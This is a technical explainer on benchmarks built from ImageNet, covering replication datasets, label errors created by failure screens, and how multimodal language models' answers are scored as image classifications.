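Researchers also use ImageNet's labels to test how quickly a model learns. The best-known set for this is mini-ImageNet, which dates from 2016. It has 100 of the 1,000 classes, with 600 small images of each. Most researchers train a model on 64 classes, adjust it on 16 and test it on the remaining 20.

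In a typical test, the model sees one labelled image from each of five new classes and then sorts other images into those classes. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The labels only show which images belong together, so the names of the classes do not matter.

The classes are new to a model only if its earlier training data did not include them. Mini-ImageNet has 600 images per class, so it has to draw on ImageNet's training images. If a supervised classifier was trained on all of ImageNet-1k, its training data therefore included both the classes and the photographs. The training data of models trained on web images almost certainly included the classes too.

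Open-ended mini-ImageNet, a version from 2021, gives the classes invented names such as "dax" and "blicket". A multimodal language model sees a few pictures with these names and then has to name another picture, so it cannot succeed by recalling the usual word. But a model that already recognises vultures only has to work out that "dax" means "vulture". ImageNet-1k cannot test whether a model can learn to recognise a new kind of thing, because pictures of all its classes have been on the web for years.

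The difficulty depends on which classes the tester chooses. Telling a husky from a malamute takes much more learning than telling it from a teapot, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the classes were chosen. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent if the tester offers two invented names and close to zero if the model can reply with any word.

The sample size needs similar care. If a set of examples includes an unusual husky, every question that uses that set becomes harder. A hundred questions that share one set of examples therefore give a much less reliable measure of performance than a hundred questions with different sets.

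### Pairs that look alike to one model

MMVP, a test from 2024, uses pairs of photographs whose embeddings are very close together in one image model, CLIP, but far apart in another, DINOv2. A person finds a visible difference between the two photographs, such as the direction a dog is facing, and writes a question that has a different answer for each.

None of this requires a class label, and the questions can cover things the labels do not record. Mao and colleagues report results for nine kinds of difference, including direction, number and viewpoint. Because the pairs start from images that CLIP confuses, a low score for CLIP cannot be used to estimate how often it fails on ordinary photographs.

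A model usually gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so it can't score well by always giving the same answer. With two options per question, random guessing scores 25 per cent on pairs and 50 per cent on single pictures, so a reader needs to know whether a score is for pairs or single pictures.

Mao and colleagues report a score of 76.3 per cent for LIVE, compared with 42.0 for the best earlier model. The earlier image-text models' scores for each kind of difference are all multiples of one fifteenth, which fits 15 pairs per kind. Two of LIVE's scores, 76.7 and 83.3, are multiples of one thirtieth but not of one fifteenth, so LIVE's figures may count the 30 pictures in those pairs singly rather than as pairs.

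A model that is right on a share a of the pictures gets both pictures right in at least 2a − 1 of the pairs. For LIVE, that minimum would be 52.6 per cent. It would probably still be ahead, but by perhaps 11 points rather than 34.

### Questions that a model writes

The quickest way to get new questions is to have a multimodal language model write them. Mao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write interesting questions, with answers, about ImageNet's training images. They used the resulting set of about 16.4 million questions, on subjects such as colour, material and which objects are behind others, to train LIVE.

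Mao and colleagues also had Gemini supply the answers for a test on other images, and counted all of its answers as correct. LIVE scored 87.1 per cent on the ImageNet part. The score measures how often LIVE agrees with Gemini, which is what they wanted to know, rather than how often LIVE is right.

A model's agreement with the reference answers can differ a lot from its true accuracy. If g is the share of reference answers that are correct and m is the share on which the model agrees with them, the model's true accuracy is between m + g − 1 and 1 − |m − g|. If 90 per cent of Gemini's answers were correct, LIVE's true accuracy could be from about 77 to 97 per cent.

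Generated text can still be wrong when a second model is used. For *ImageNet-Think-250K* (Chitty-Venkata and Emani, 2025), two models wrote step-by-step reasoning and a conclusion for each of 250,000 images from the full ImageNet database, but people reviewed only a subset of the results. The paper gives the number of classes as both 10,450 and 15,234, so anyone who uses the set should count them from the files.

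The model that writes the questions also determines their subjects. When Mao and colleagues had Gemini sort the generated questions into 66 kinds, about 2.2 million were about identifying materials and 140 were about repeating patterns. Anyone who wants a balanced test has to set the number of questions of each kind in advance.

ImageNet's labels can help check answers about which object is present, but people have to look at the photographs to check answers about its colour or position. They should answer each question before seeing the model's answer, so that they do not simply confirm it. At 20 seconds each, one person can answer 1,000 questions in less than six hours, so a test of that size should usually be checked in full.

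A model may be able to guess the correct answer without looking closely at the image. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined this with several existing tests. Without any image, accuracy fell to about chance. But on a test that asks whether a named object is present, removing three-quarters of the image information that reached the language model lowered the scores of two of the models by only about three points.

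They then blacked out the object in pictures where the right answer had been "yes". Seven models still answered "yes" for 67 to 94 per cent of the pictures. The outline remained visible, so some of those answers were reasonable. When a black box covered the outline as well, the range was 44 to 84 per cent. When the team replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered "yes" for 27 to 63 per cent. The rest of the scene was often enough for the models to guess what ought to be there.

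A benchmark builder can run the same checks on ImageNet with little extra work, because its bounding boxes already mark the labelled objects. The first check leaves out the image, and any question that several models still answer correctly needs rewriting. The second covers the object with a plain rectangle. If accuracy on questions about the object hardly changes, the test is measuring what models predict from the rest of the scene.

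## Collecting new photographs and keeping the hard ones

A benchmark builder can keep ImageNet's class names and collect new photographs for them instead of altering the existing ones. Any model that already classifies images into ImageNet's classes can be tested on the new photographs without retraining. Some builders also discard every photograph that current models classify correctly, so that the test stays difficult for longer. But new photographs need new labels, and discarding the easy photographs leaves a larger share of mislabeled ones among the rest.

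### Which classes the new sets could include

| Test set | Pictures | ImageNet-1k classes | What decided the classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 photographs from Flickr | 1,000 | it repeats the original collection |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 photographs taken in people's homes | 113 | workers needed the object at home |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 drawings, toys, sculptures and similar | 200 | enough such pictures exist, and the classes are easy to tell apart |
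| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 sketches | 1,000 | it copies the validation set's categories |

### ImageNet-V2 and its lower scores

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes how a team built ImageNet-V2 by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and Mechanical Turk workers then checked them in much the same way as for ImageNet. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it as belonging to its class. The workers also judged some of the original validation images, so the team could measure both groups in the same way and choose ten new pictures per class with a spread of frequencies similar to that of the originals.

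Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet went from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent, and the best model of the time from 82.9 to 72.2. The ranking barely changed, and the scores fitted a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, a gain of ten points on the validation set goes with a gain of about eleven on ImageNet-V2. If the years researchers spent adjusting models to the validation set had inflated the scores, later models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones.

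The team suspected instead that the new pictures were a little harder, because of small differences in how workers had judged them. It drew two more sets from the same candidates to see how much the choice of pictures mattered:

| How the team chose pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| same spread as the validation set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| at least 70% of workers selected the picture | 85% | −3.2 points |
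| the ten most selected pictures in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The average frequency for the validation set was 71 per cent. The team removed incorrect pictures from all three sets by hand, but average accuracy still differs by 14 points between the first and the last. Anyone who reports a score on ImageNet-V2 should therefore say which version they used, although most papers use the first.

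### How much of the drop comes from the collection method

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the step that matched the frequencies. With only about ten workers per picture, chance has a large effect on each measurement. They compare the problem to having one pile of coins that always land heads and another of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two groups look identical, but the fair coins will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

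In the same way, the Flickr pictures with high measured frequencies included some mediocre ones that had been lucky with their workers. The original images had already passed one check, so fewer of them owed a high frequency to luck. In a simplified model of this, matching with n workers per picture produces a set in which only part of the pictures resembles the originals, while the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates:

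share that resembles the originals = n / (n + k)

The constant k depends on how the true frequencies are spread. With k = 4, as in one of their illustrations, ten workers would leave 29 per cent of the set no better than unfiltered search results, and 40 workers would leave 9 per cent.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the first measurement. After the researchers corrected for this discrepancy, only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

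Anzaku and colleagues emphasise a different cause of the drop, pictures that show more than one class. In the relabelled data they used, these make up about 48 per cent of ImageNet-V2 and 16 per cent of the validation set. Across 315 models, accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points with the original labels. When any valid label counted as correct, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point.

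However, different teams had relabelled the two sets, and the team that worked on ImageNet-V2 may have searched more thoroughly for extra labels. Anzaku and colleagues also note that Shankar's team found more than one label in 30 per cent of validation images and 34.4 per cent of ImageNet-V2 images, a much smaller difference. Extra labels also make a set easier under this scoring, so the relabelling may account for part of the smaller accuracy gap.

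The two explanations probably overlap, since workers may be less likely to select a picture in which other objects draw attention away from the labelled one. Both suggest that the reported drop in accuracy greatly overstates how much worse models are on new photographs of the same kind.

A builder who selects pictures by vote can avoid overestimating how recognisable they are by using one group of workers to choose the pictures and another to rate them. Engstrom and colleagues tried this with the original ImageNet-V2 votes. They found that the selection frequency, the share of workers who say a picture matches its label, was two to three percentage points too high when calculated from the votes used to choose the pictures.

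### Household objects in unusual positions

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) contains 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, meant to exclude the clues that usually come with an object, such as a typical background. Workers photographed objects in their own homes, following random instructions about the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint.

This method excludes most ImageNet classes, such as vultures and volcanoes, because few people could pose them at home. Only 113 of ObjectNet's categories match ImageNet-1k classes, and some of the matches are loose. For example, ObjectNet has a general category for chairs, but ImageNet-1k has only four specific kinds, so the tester has to decide which of the four to accept for an ordinary chair.

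Models trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45 per cent worse on the shared categories. The choice of classes explains little of this drop, because the same classes are only slightly harder than average within ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a critique, argues that because the models had to classify whole cluttered scenes, the test did not separate recognising an object from finding it. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as largely centred and unobstructed, but a picture of a centred teapot can still include other objects, such as a kettle or a toaster.

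*Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) provides a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures, so a builder can measure the effect of the clutter by testing models on the whole picture and on the object alone. ObjectNet's terms forbid training or adjusting any model on its pictures. Each picture has a red border one pixel wide, which helps people find copies that have leaked into training data. The tester has to remove the border before running a model.

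ObjectNet is a better source than ImageNet's validation set for claims about household objects, because its photographs come from real homes and their labels don't depend on a search engine.

### Drawings, toys and sketches

ImageNet's original workers were told to choose only photographs. For ImageNet-R, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) instead looked for other depictions of the classes, searching Flickr for class names together with words such as "cartoon", "origami" and "tattoo". Crowd workers checked the results, and graduate students then removed pictures with a wrong label or more than one valid label.

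ImageNet-R covers 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The classes had to be easy to find in forms such as drawings or toys, as strawberries are and radiators are not. They were also chosen to avoid close lookalikes, since workers could hardly tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier.

A shorter list of more distinct classes is easier for models too. ResNet-50 scores about 76 per cent on the full validation set, but 92.1 per cent on the validation images from ImageNet-R's classes. It scores 36.1 per cent on ImageNet-R itself. The drop should be measured on the same classes, which makes it 56 points rather than 40.

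*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which was designed to match the validation set in scale and keeps all 1,000 classes. These include terriers and other classes that may be impossible to tell apart in a sketch, so some mistakes will reflect the class list rather than the model.

ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so the two sets are not independent. Before including them, Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class with the wrong pictures. Anyone who uses ImageNet-Sketch directly should do the same.

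### Estimating wrong labels from two models

Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in these sets without relabelling them. They used two models, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, that tend to make different mistakes. The method has three steps:

1. Take the validation images on which both models give the same answer, and use ReImageNet's labels to find how often that answer is wrong.
2. Take the pictures in the new set on which both models agree, and find how often their answer differs from the set's own label.
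3. Subtract the first rate from the second, and multiply the difference by the number of pictures in step 2.

For ImageNet-V2, the models agreed on 6,801 pictures, so the estimate is:

(11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 ≈ 436 wrong labels

The comparison uses only the ImageNet classes that appear in each new set. The results were:

| Test set | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet | Shared answer differs from the new label | Minimum wrong labels | Share of the set |
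|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 4.74% | 11.15% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.57% | 14.80% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 2.97% | 4.99% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 4.74% | 13.38% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
| ObjectNet | 5.30% | 8.96% | 436 | 2.3% |
| CounterAnimal (animal photographs) | 1.95% | 4.76% | 293 | 2.2% |

Volkov and colleagues call these lower bounds because the method misses any wrong label on a picture where the two models disagree. But the figures are lower bounds only if the models are wrong equally often on old and new pictures when they agree. Harder pictures could lead both models to the same mistake more often, and the method would count those mistakes as wrong labels. This is a particular concern for ImageNet-A, whose builders chose pictures that a model had got wrong.

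The estimate may also count some labels that are correct but incomplete, because the new sets usually have one label per picture, while ReImageNet accepts several.

The rates in the third column are 1.7 to 5.8 times those in the second, and Volkov and colleagues conclude that the new sets amplify ImageNet's errors. But the second column uses ImageNet's corrected labels, so these ratios cannot show that the new labels are worse than the original ones. ImageNet-V2 can be compared more directly with the original validation set. A human relabelling led by Anzaku implies that 11.9 per cent of ImageNet-V2's labels are wrong, while ReaL, which used a similar method, gives 15.7 per cent for the validation set.

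### Keeping only what models get wrong

Three well-known test sets use a failure screen, a rule that keeps only the pictures that chosen models get wrong. Guo describes the rules in *Hard or Mislabeled?*:

- ImageNet-A has 7,500 web photographs from 200 classes. The builders kept photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong on ten different crops, and people then selected clear pictures of a single object.
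- ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 pictures from seven existing sets, about half of them from ImageNet itself. CLIP had to fail on 324 crops of each picture, taken at 36 zoom levels and nine positions. The builders then removed 2,280 pictures with debatable labels.
- ImageNet-D consists of pictures from an image generator that four models all got wrong.

Selecting photographs that models repeatedly get wrong cannot separate hard images from mislabelled ones. If someone has labelled a photograph of a ferret "mink", every model that recognises the ferret is marked wrong.

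Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's validation images, where ReImageNet shows which labels are wrong. The filters came from 103 public classifiers: 67 supervised classifiers, 22 image-text models and 14 models that had trained on very large image collections before learning ImageNet's classes. Without the images marked "not sure", the overall error rate is 11.1 per cent rather than 12.1. The table shows how it rises when more of the supervised classifiers have to fail:

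| Rule | Images that survive | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| no screen | 100% | 11.1% |
| one ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 28% |
| at least 50 of 66 classifiers fail | 11.5% | 42% |
| all 66 fail | 3.8% | 61% |

With ReaL as the reference, the last figure is 69 per cent, so the result does not depend on trusting ReImageNet alone.

### Why the share of wrong labels rises

The arithmetic behind the table is short. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, and f the share of all images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then:

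θ = π × c / f

For the strictest rule, θ is 61 per cent, π is 11.1 and f is 3.8. Rearranging gives:

c = θ × f / π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

About 21 per cent of the wrongly labelled images therefore survive. For the correctly labelled ones, the same calculation uses the remaining shares:

(1 − θ) × f / (1 − π) = 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889 ≈ 0.017

The screen keeps fewer than 2 per cent of them. It removes most images of both kinds, but it removes the correctly labelled ones much more thoroughly, so they end up in the minority.

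A further 26 per cent of the survivors are not hard in the intended sense either. Their labels are correct, but they show several labelled objects, so a model can fail by naming a different one. Only 11 per cent, or 204 images, have a correct label, show a single labelled object and are misclassified by all 66 classifiers even when equivalent class names count as correct.

At the same level of strictness, a method for finding label errors selects mostly the same images as the screen. Guo ranked the images by the average probability the classifiers gave to the label. Of the images with the lowest averages, 58 per cent had wrong labels, and the screen had also kept 77 per cent of them. A builder who publishes only the images that classifiers fail on therefore publishes much the same list that someone else would use to look for labels to correct.

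This problem gets worse as models improve. Wrongly labelled images account for 18 per cent of AlexNet's mistakes and 42 per cent of those made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

### Predicting the error rate of a screen

Guo found that the number of survivors matters more than how the rule selects them. A single formula describes 462 screens with an average error of 1.4 points:

θ ≈ 1.3 × π × f^(−0.47)

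Each time the share of survivors halves, the share of wrong labels rises by a factor of about 1.4. Guo fitted the formula to the supervised classifiers and then tested it on the other two groups of models, where its predictions were off by about 2.5 points on average.

Guo also applied the rules of the three published sets to the validation images. The predictions below come from slightly different versions of the formula for different kinds of screen:

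| Rule | Images that survive | Wrong labels, measured | Wrong labels, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | 10.8% | 41.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet-Hard | 3.3% | 53.6% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.3% | 24.1% | 60.4% |

These figures come from a test of the rules and are not error rates for the published sets, which contain different pictures and went through different checks. For instance, an image generator made ImageNet-D's pictures, so their labels could be wrong for different reasons.

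The formula is less reliable on new photographs. For the ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 classifiers missed, it predicted that 46 per cent would have wrong labels, but 67 per cent did.

### ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A

Guo matched 5,646 pictures in the published ImageNet-Hard to their originals in the validation set. ReImageNet has a clear verdict on 5,464 of these, and for 32 per cent of those 5,464, none of the answers that ImageNet-Hard accepts is correct. The benchmark's builders had estimated, after their own cleaning, that 14.7 per cent of the labels were wrong, but they did not describe how they checked.

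The rest of ImageNet-Hard comes mostly from ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. Guo's volunteer checked 200 of those pictures without seeing any model's answers and found wrong labels on 41 per cent of the 143 clear enough to judge. The figure for ObjectNet's photographs was 66 per cent, which may be too high. Their labels record what a worker was asked to photograph, so the volunteer may have rejected correctly labelled objects that were unrecognisable from the angle shown.

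In ImageNet-A, which is the exception, the same volunteer found wrong labels on 10 per cent of 140 pictures, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 16. Correcting for missed errors raises the estimate to 14 per cent. The rate for the validation images of the same 200 classes is 6.5 per cent, which is within the first interval, so there is no clear sign that the published set has a higher error rate. However, another 60 pictures were unclear, which widens the possible range to between 7 and 37 per cent.

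This result of 10 per cent is compatible with ReImageNet's estimate for ImageNet-A, which was an error rate of at least 5.8 per cent. The figure of 14.8 per cent in that calculation applies only to pictures on which two strong models agreed.

ImageNet-A's short class list explains part of the exception. When Guo let the classifier predict any of the 1,000 classes, 6.9 per cent of the images were kept, and 28 per cent of those had wrong labels. With only 200 classes, far fewer images were kept, but the share with wrong labels hardly changed. The shorter list removes many possible confusions, and seems to do so about equally for images with right and wrong labels, so the small number of images kept makes the rule look stricter than it is.

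Even so, 24 per cent is well above 6.5 per cent. The people who selected clear, single-object pictures for ImageNet-A probably removed many of the remaining errors, although Guo did not test that step. AdVQA, a set of questions about images, also suggests that human checks can remove such errors. Its builders kept questions that fooled a model, then had people confirm that each one was valid. Its answers are in dispute 10.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19.2 per cent for VQA v2, an ordinary set of such questions.

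### What the errors do to rankings

Guo rescored all 103 models on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard. When ReImageNet's labels counted as correct in addition to the original answers, the best model's score rose from 62.5 to 70.5 per cent. But this method still gave models credit for matching original labels that were wrong. A stricter version accepted only ReImageNet's labels and left out pictures with no valid class. On the remaining pictures, the same model's score rose from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent, because it lost almost as much credit for wrong answers as it gained for right ones.

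The models' order changed little under the stricter scoring. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings was 0.93, which means about 3.5 per cent of model pairs swapped places. No model in the top ten moved by more than two places.

Comparisons between kinds of model depend more on which answers are used. Guo used the supervised classifiers to predict each model's score on ImageNet-Hard from its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The image-text models scored an average of 3.7 points below the prediction with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with corrected answers. Language models had supplied some of those corrections. On the half that people had relabelled, the image-text models still scored below the prediction, but the corrections narrowed the gap from 12.5 points to 8.4.

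Screening also puts the model used for it at a disadvantage that stricter labels cannot remove. The version of CLIP used to build ImageNet-Hard ranks last of the 103 models, behind even AlexNet, because the set contains only pictures that this version got wrong, so its score should not appear in the ranking.

### An audit for a new failure screen

Guo's results on the validation images show the drawback of checking the images that survive screening. The table counts an image as verified if both relabellings give it only its original label. The accuracies are averages for 36 models that were not used in the screening.

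| Classifiers that had to fail | Survivors | Verified | Accuracy on survivors | Accuracy on verified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 66 | 7,303 | 694 | 28% | 50% |
| 50 of 66 | 5,735 | 444 | 22% | 44% |
| all 66 | 1,892 | 41 | 7% | 25% |

The verified images are still hard for the same models, which average 79 per cent on the whole validation set. But few of the images left after filtering pass the check. At the middle setting, 444 of 50,000 images remain, so a benchmark builder who wanted 500 would need about 56,000 candidates. The strictest setting leaves almost none.

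A builder can plan and check a screen as follows:

1. Before collecting anything, run the screen on ImageNet's validation images and look up the survivors in ReImageNet and ReaL. If the new test has a shorter class list, repeat this with all 1,000 classes.
2. Use the formula for a rough forecast. If 10 per cent of the candidates have wrong labels and 5 per cent of them survive, it predicts wrong labels on about 53 per cent of the survivors. On a new collection of photographs, the true figure could be well above or below that.
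3. Choose a moderate rule, such as failure by three-quarters of the models, and include several kinds of model among the filters.
4. Have people check every survivor, without showing them which answers the models gave. If there are too many, check a random sample of about 400 first.
5. Remove pictures with wrong labels. For pictures with several valid labels, either accept all of them or leave the pictures out.
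6. Leave the filter models out of the ranking, and test models that played no part in the screening.
7. Publish the number of candidates, survivors and verified pictures, the error rate before cleaning, and each model's accuracy under both the original and the corrected answers.

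## Asking models to name what they see

When a multimodal language model replies in its own words, the tester has to match the reply to one of the 1,000 classes before scoring it. A reply such as "dog" for a Norwich terrier, or "kayak" for the class "canoe", can describe the picture correctly but still be wrong according to the class list. How the tester asks the question and interprets the reply can change a model's score by more than 50 points on the same photographs.

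### Three answer formats

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compared three ways of asking a model what an image shows. The prompts below are shortened, and the answers are invented examples for a photo of a Norwich terrier.

| Format | Prompt | Answer | How the answer becomes a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | Name the main object as specifically as you can, for example "golden retriever puppy". | "small brown terrier" | software finds the class name closest in meaning |
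| Four options | What is the main object? A: teapot. B: Norwich terrier. C: volcano. D: container ship. Return only the letter. | "B" | the letter stands for a class |
| Full list | Here are 1,000 class names. Return the one that best describes the main subject. | "Norwich terrier" | the answer has to match a name on the list, ignoring capitals |

For open answers, a text encoder converts the reply and every class name into embeddings. The reply then goes to the class whose embedding is most similar:

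class = the c that maximises cos(g(reply), g(c))

Here g is the text encoder, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

Listing all 1,000 class names in the prompt is the closest match to what a supervised classifier does, but the names take up more than 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). Many older open models could take only about 4,000, which is one reason earlier studies preferred a short list of options.

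### What GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL score in each format

The study's main results for GPT-4o, a commercial model, and Qwen3-VL, an open one, are as follows. All of them use the original labels.

| Format | Images | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 31,250 | 70.9% | 68.7% |
| Full list | 31,250 | 75.4% | 63.9% |
| Full list, with off-list answers moved to the nearest class | 31,250 | 76.4% | 66.7% |
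| Full list | 625 | 74.7% | 64.2% |
| Four options, wrong ones easily confused with the label | 625 | 90.7% | 85.8% |
| Four options, wrong ones with similar names | 625 | 95.9% | 93.1% |
| Four options, wrong ones random | 625 | 99.6% | 99.3% |

The larger set has 50 images from each of 625 classes, which exclude most wild animals. The smaller set has one image per class.

GPT-4o does better with the full list than with open answers, while Qwen3-VL does worse. The gap between them is about two points in one of these formats and over eleven in the other, but it almost disappears with random options. LLaVA-OneVision, another open model, also scored 99.3 per cent with random options but only 42.6 per cent with the full list. All three models score above 99 per cent with random options, so that format is not useful for ranking them.

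Those near-perfect scores also count many wrong answers as correct. According to the study's relabelling, 88 of the 625 photographs have a wrong original label. GPT-4o chose the original label for all but two or three photographs, so it must have chosen at least 85 of the wrong ones. It had little alternative, since the other options were random and the prompt did not offer "none of these".

Comparing scores across formats can make a newer model look worse. GPT-5.4 scored 72.5 per cent in tests by Volkov and colleagues, below GPT-4o's best score of 76.4. But they used open answers for every multimodal language model, and they tested all 1,000 classes, leaving out images with no valid class. Qwen3-VL answered in the open format in both studies and scored 68.7 per cent in the first and 71.0 in theirs, so the change of images seems to add about two points. Adding that to GPT-4o's open score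 of 70.9 puts it roughly level with GPT-5.4. We can't tell from these figures how GPT-5.4 would do with a list.

### Answers outside the list

Models sometimes answer with a name that is not among the 1,000, even when prompted to choose from them. This happened for 0.9 per cent of images with InternVL3.5, 5.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 10.5 per cent with Qwen3-VL and 26.8 per cent with LLaVA-OneVision.

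Researchers often call these off-list answers hallucinations, but some are reasonable. One photograph originally labelled "breakwater" shows a seabird. GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not a class, and the annotators chose "albatross" and "mountain". On images that show nothing from the list, an off-list answer may be the only true one, and the share of such answers rose to 16.4 per cent for GPT-4o and 24.2 per cent for Qwen3-VL. About a third of GPT-4o's off-list answers were part of a class name, and 6 per cent were some form of "I don't know".

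The study repairs an off-list answer by treating it like an open one and mapping it to the nearest class name. This added 1.0 point to GPT-4o's score, 2.9 to Qwen3-VL's and 9.3 to LLaVA-OneVision's. The study reports that, judged by the corrected labels, the repair was right for 34 per cent of GPT-4o's off-list answers and 39 per cent of Qwen3-VL's. These rates count every answer to an image with no valid class as correct. Without those images, the rates are 23 per cent (334 of 1,427) and 32 per cent (950 of 2,965), so most of the two models' off-list answers stay wrong after the repair.

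The result also depends on the text encoder and how the class names are phrased. Across different choices of these, Qwen3-VL's open answers scored from 57.7 to 68.7 per cent and GPT-4o's from 63.9 to 70.9. The study picked the best encoder for each model using the same photographs it reported results on, which slightly inflates the open and repaired scores. Benchmark builders can avoid this by choosing the encoder on separate images.

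Another solution is to calculate the probability the model assigns to each class name and choose the most probable. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, from 22.8 to 35.3 per cent. Correcting for names that are probable regardless of the image raised it to 47.6 per cent. The method requires a separate calculation for each of the 1,000 names and access to probabilities that commercial models may not provide.

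### Choosing the wrong options

Random wrong options make a question easy because they seldom include anything similar to the right answer. ImageNet-1k has 23 kinds of terrier, but if a tester draws three wrong options at random for a Norwich terrier, the chance that any of them is another terrier is only about 6 per cent. With 25 wrong options, the chance is about 43 per cent.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* tried two ways of finding harder wrong options. The first used a language model to find similar class names. For "computer keyboard" it found "typewriter keyboard", which is a good wrong option, but for "lens cap" it found "swimming cap" and "shower cap", which look nothing like a lens cap. The second chose the classes that EVA-02, a supervised classifier, most often confuses with the right one.

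The study reports that scores drop by 10 to 15 points when these confusable options replace random ones, but its detailed results vary more widely. The drop is 9 points for GPT-4o, 13.5 for Qwen3-VL, 16 for InternVL3.5 and 19 for LLaVA-OneVision. Weaker models lose more, which helps the test separate them from stronger ones.

The classes that models confuse often overlap, so an option chosen to be hard may also be correct. The study removed any wrong option that its corrected labels listed for the image. A benchmark builder should also remove equivalent classes, such as "notebook computer" when the answer is "laptop". As with a failure screen, the classifier used to find the confusions should not be one of the models compared.

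### Reading a free answer

The simplest rule for scoring open answers accepts a reply only if it is exactly the class name. A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the name, and a third matches replies to the name by meaning. Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024) tried all three on ImageNet in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*. LLaVA, which answers in full sentences, scored 0 per cent under the first rule, 23 per cent under the second and 45 per cent under the third.

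The "contains" rule rejects "a mountain lion" for the class "cougar", although they are the same animal. It can be too lenient as well, since a reply that lists several guesses passes if one of them is right. Ging and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements on a set of general questions about images. The correlation was 0.53 for exact matches, 0.91 for the "contains" rule and 0.97 when GPT-4 judged the replies after seeing ten examples.

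A judging model needs instructions about how specific an answer has to be. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on ten datasets other than ImageNet, with a small Llama model as the judge. On datasets of car and aircraft models, none of LLaVA-OneVision's replies contained the right name, but the judge accepted 77 per cent of them. The judge tended to accept true but general answers, so that figure does not mean LLaVA-OneVision could tell one car from another.

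They therefore sorted replies into four groups: correct and specific, correct but general ("dog" for a pug), wrong but close ("pomeranian" for a pug), and entirely wrong. Telling the models to be specific made results worse. Naming the subject in the question, as in "What type of flower is in this image?", turned an average of 12.5 per cent of general answers into specific ones. Someone building a benchmark from ImageNet could do this if the test covered only one kind of thing, though the question would then reveal part of the answer.

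Conti and colleagues also found that 30 to 60 per cent of the replies in the last group matched something else in the picture, according to an automatic tagging program. On ImageNet, many such replies count as correct when scoring accepts several valid labels per image.

### Why earlier studies reached opposite verdicts

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* used the "contains" rule. GPT-4 Turbo scored 48.5 per cent on ImageNet with open answers and 60.6 per cent with the class names in the prompt, while CLIP scored 74.8 per cent. The study concluded that visually-grounded language models were far worse than CLIP at classifying images, even though many of them use CLIP to process images.

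Later the same year, *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reported that recent models had caught up with CLIP. Given 26 options, with the wrong ones chosen at random, Qwen2-VL scored 97.4 per cent and CLIP 96.3.

Both studies tested LLaVA-1.5. It scored 22.8 per cent with open answers in the first and 76.3 per cent with 26 options in the second, so the format explains much of the difference. But it still scored 20 points below CLIP in the second study, so the easier format alone did not bring the models level. Qwen2-VL was also a better model than LLaVA-1.5, but it is hard to judge how close it really came to CLIP because both scores were so near the top of the scale.

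Liu and colleagues tried wrong options with similar names, and Qwen2-VL lost 2.3 points. The 2026 study used a similar method with four options, and Qwen3-VL lost 6.2 points. The first drop may be smaller because 25 random options often already include something similar, so replacing them changes less.

*CARPE* (Lee, Cai and Zhao, 2026) still cites the older conclusion as a general limitation of such models. In the paper's own test, LLaVA-1.5 scored only 26.4 per cent on ImageNet. Although that result is good evidence about LLaVA-1.5, it is weak evidence about models released since.

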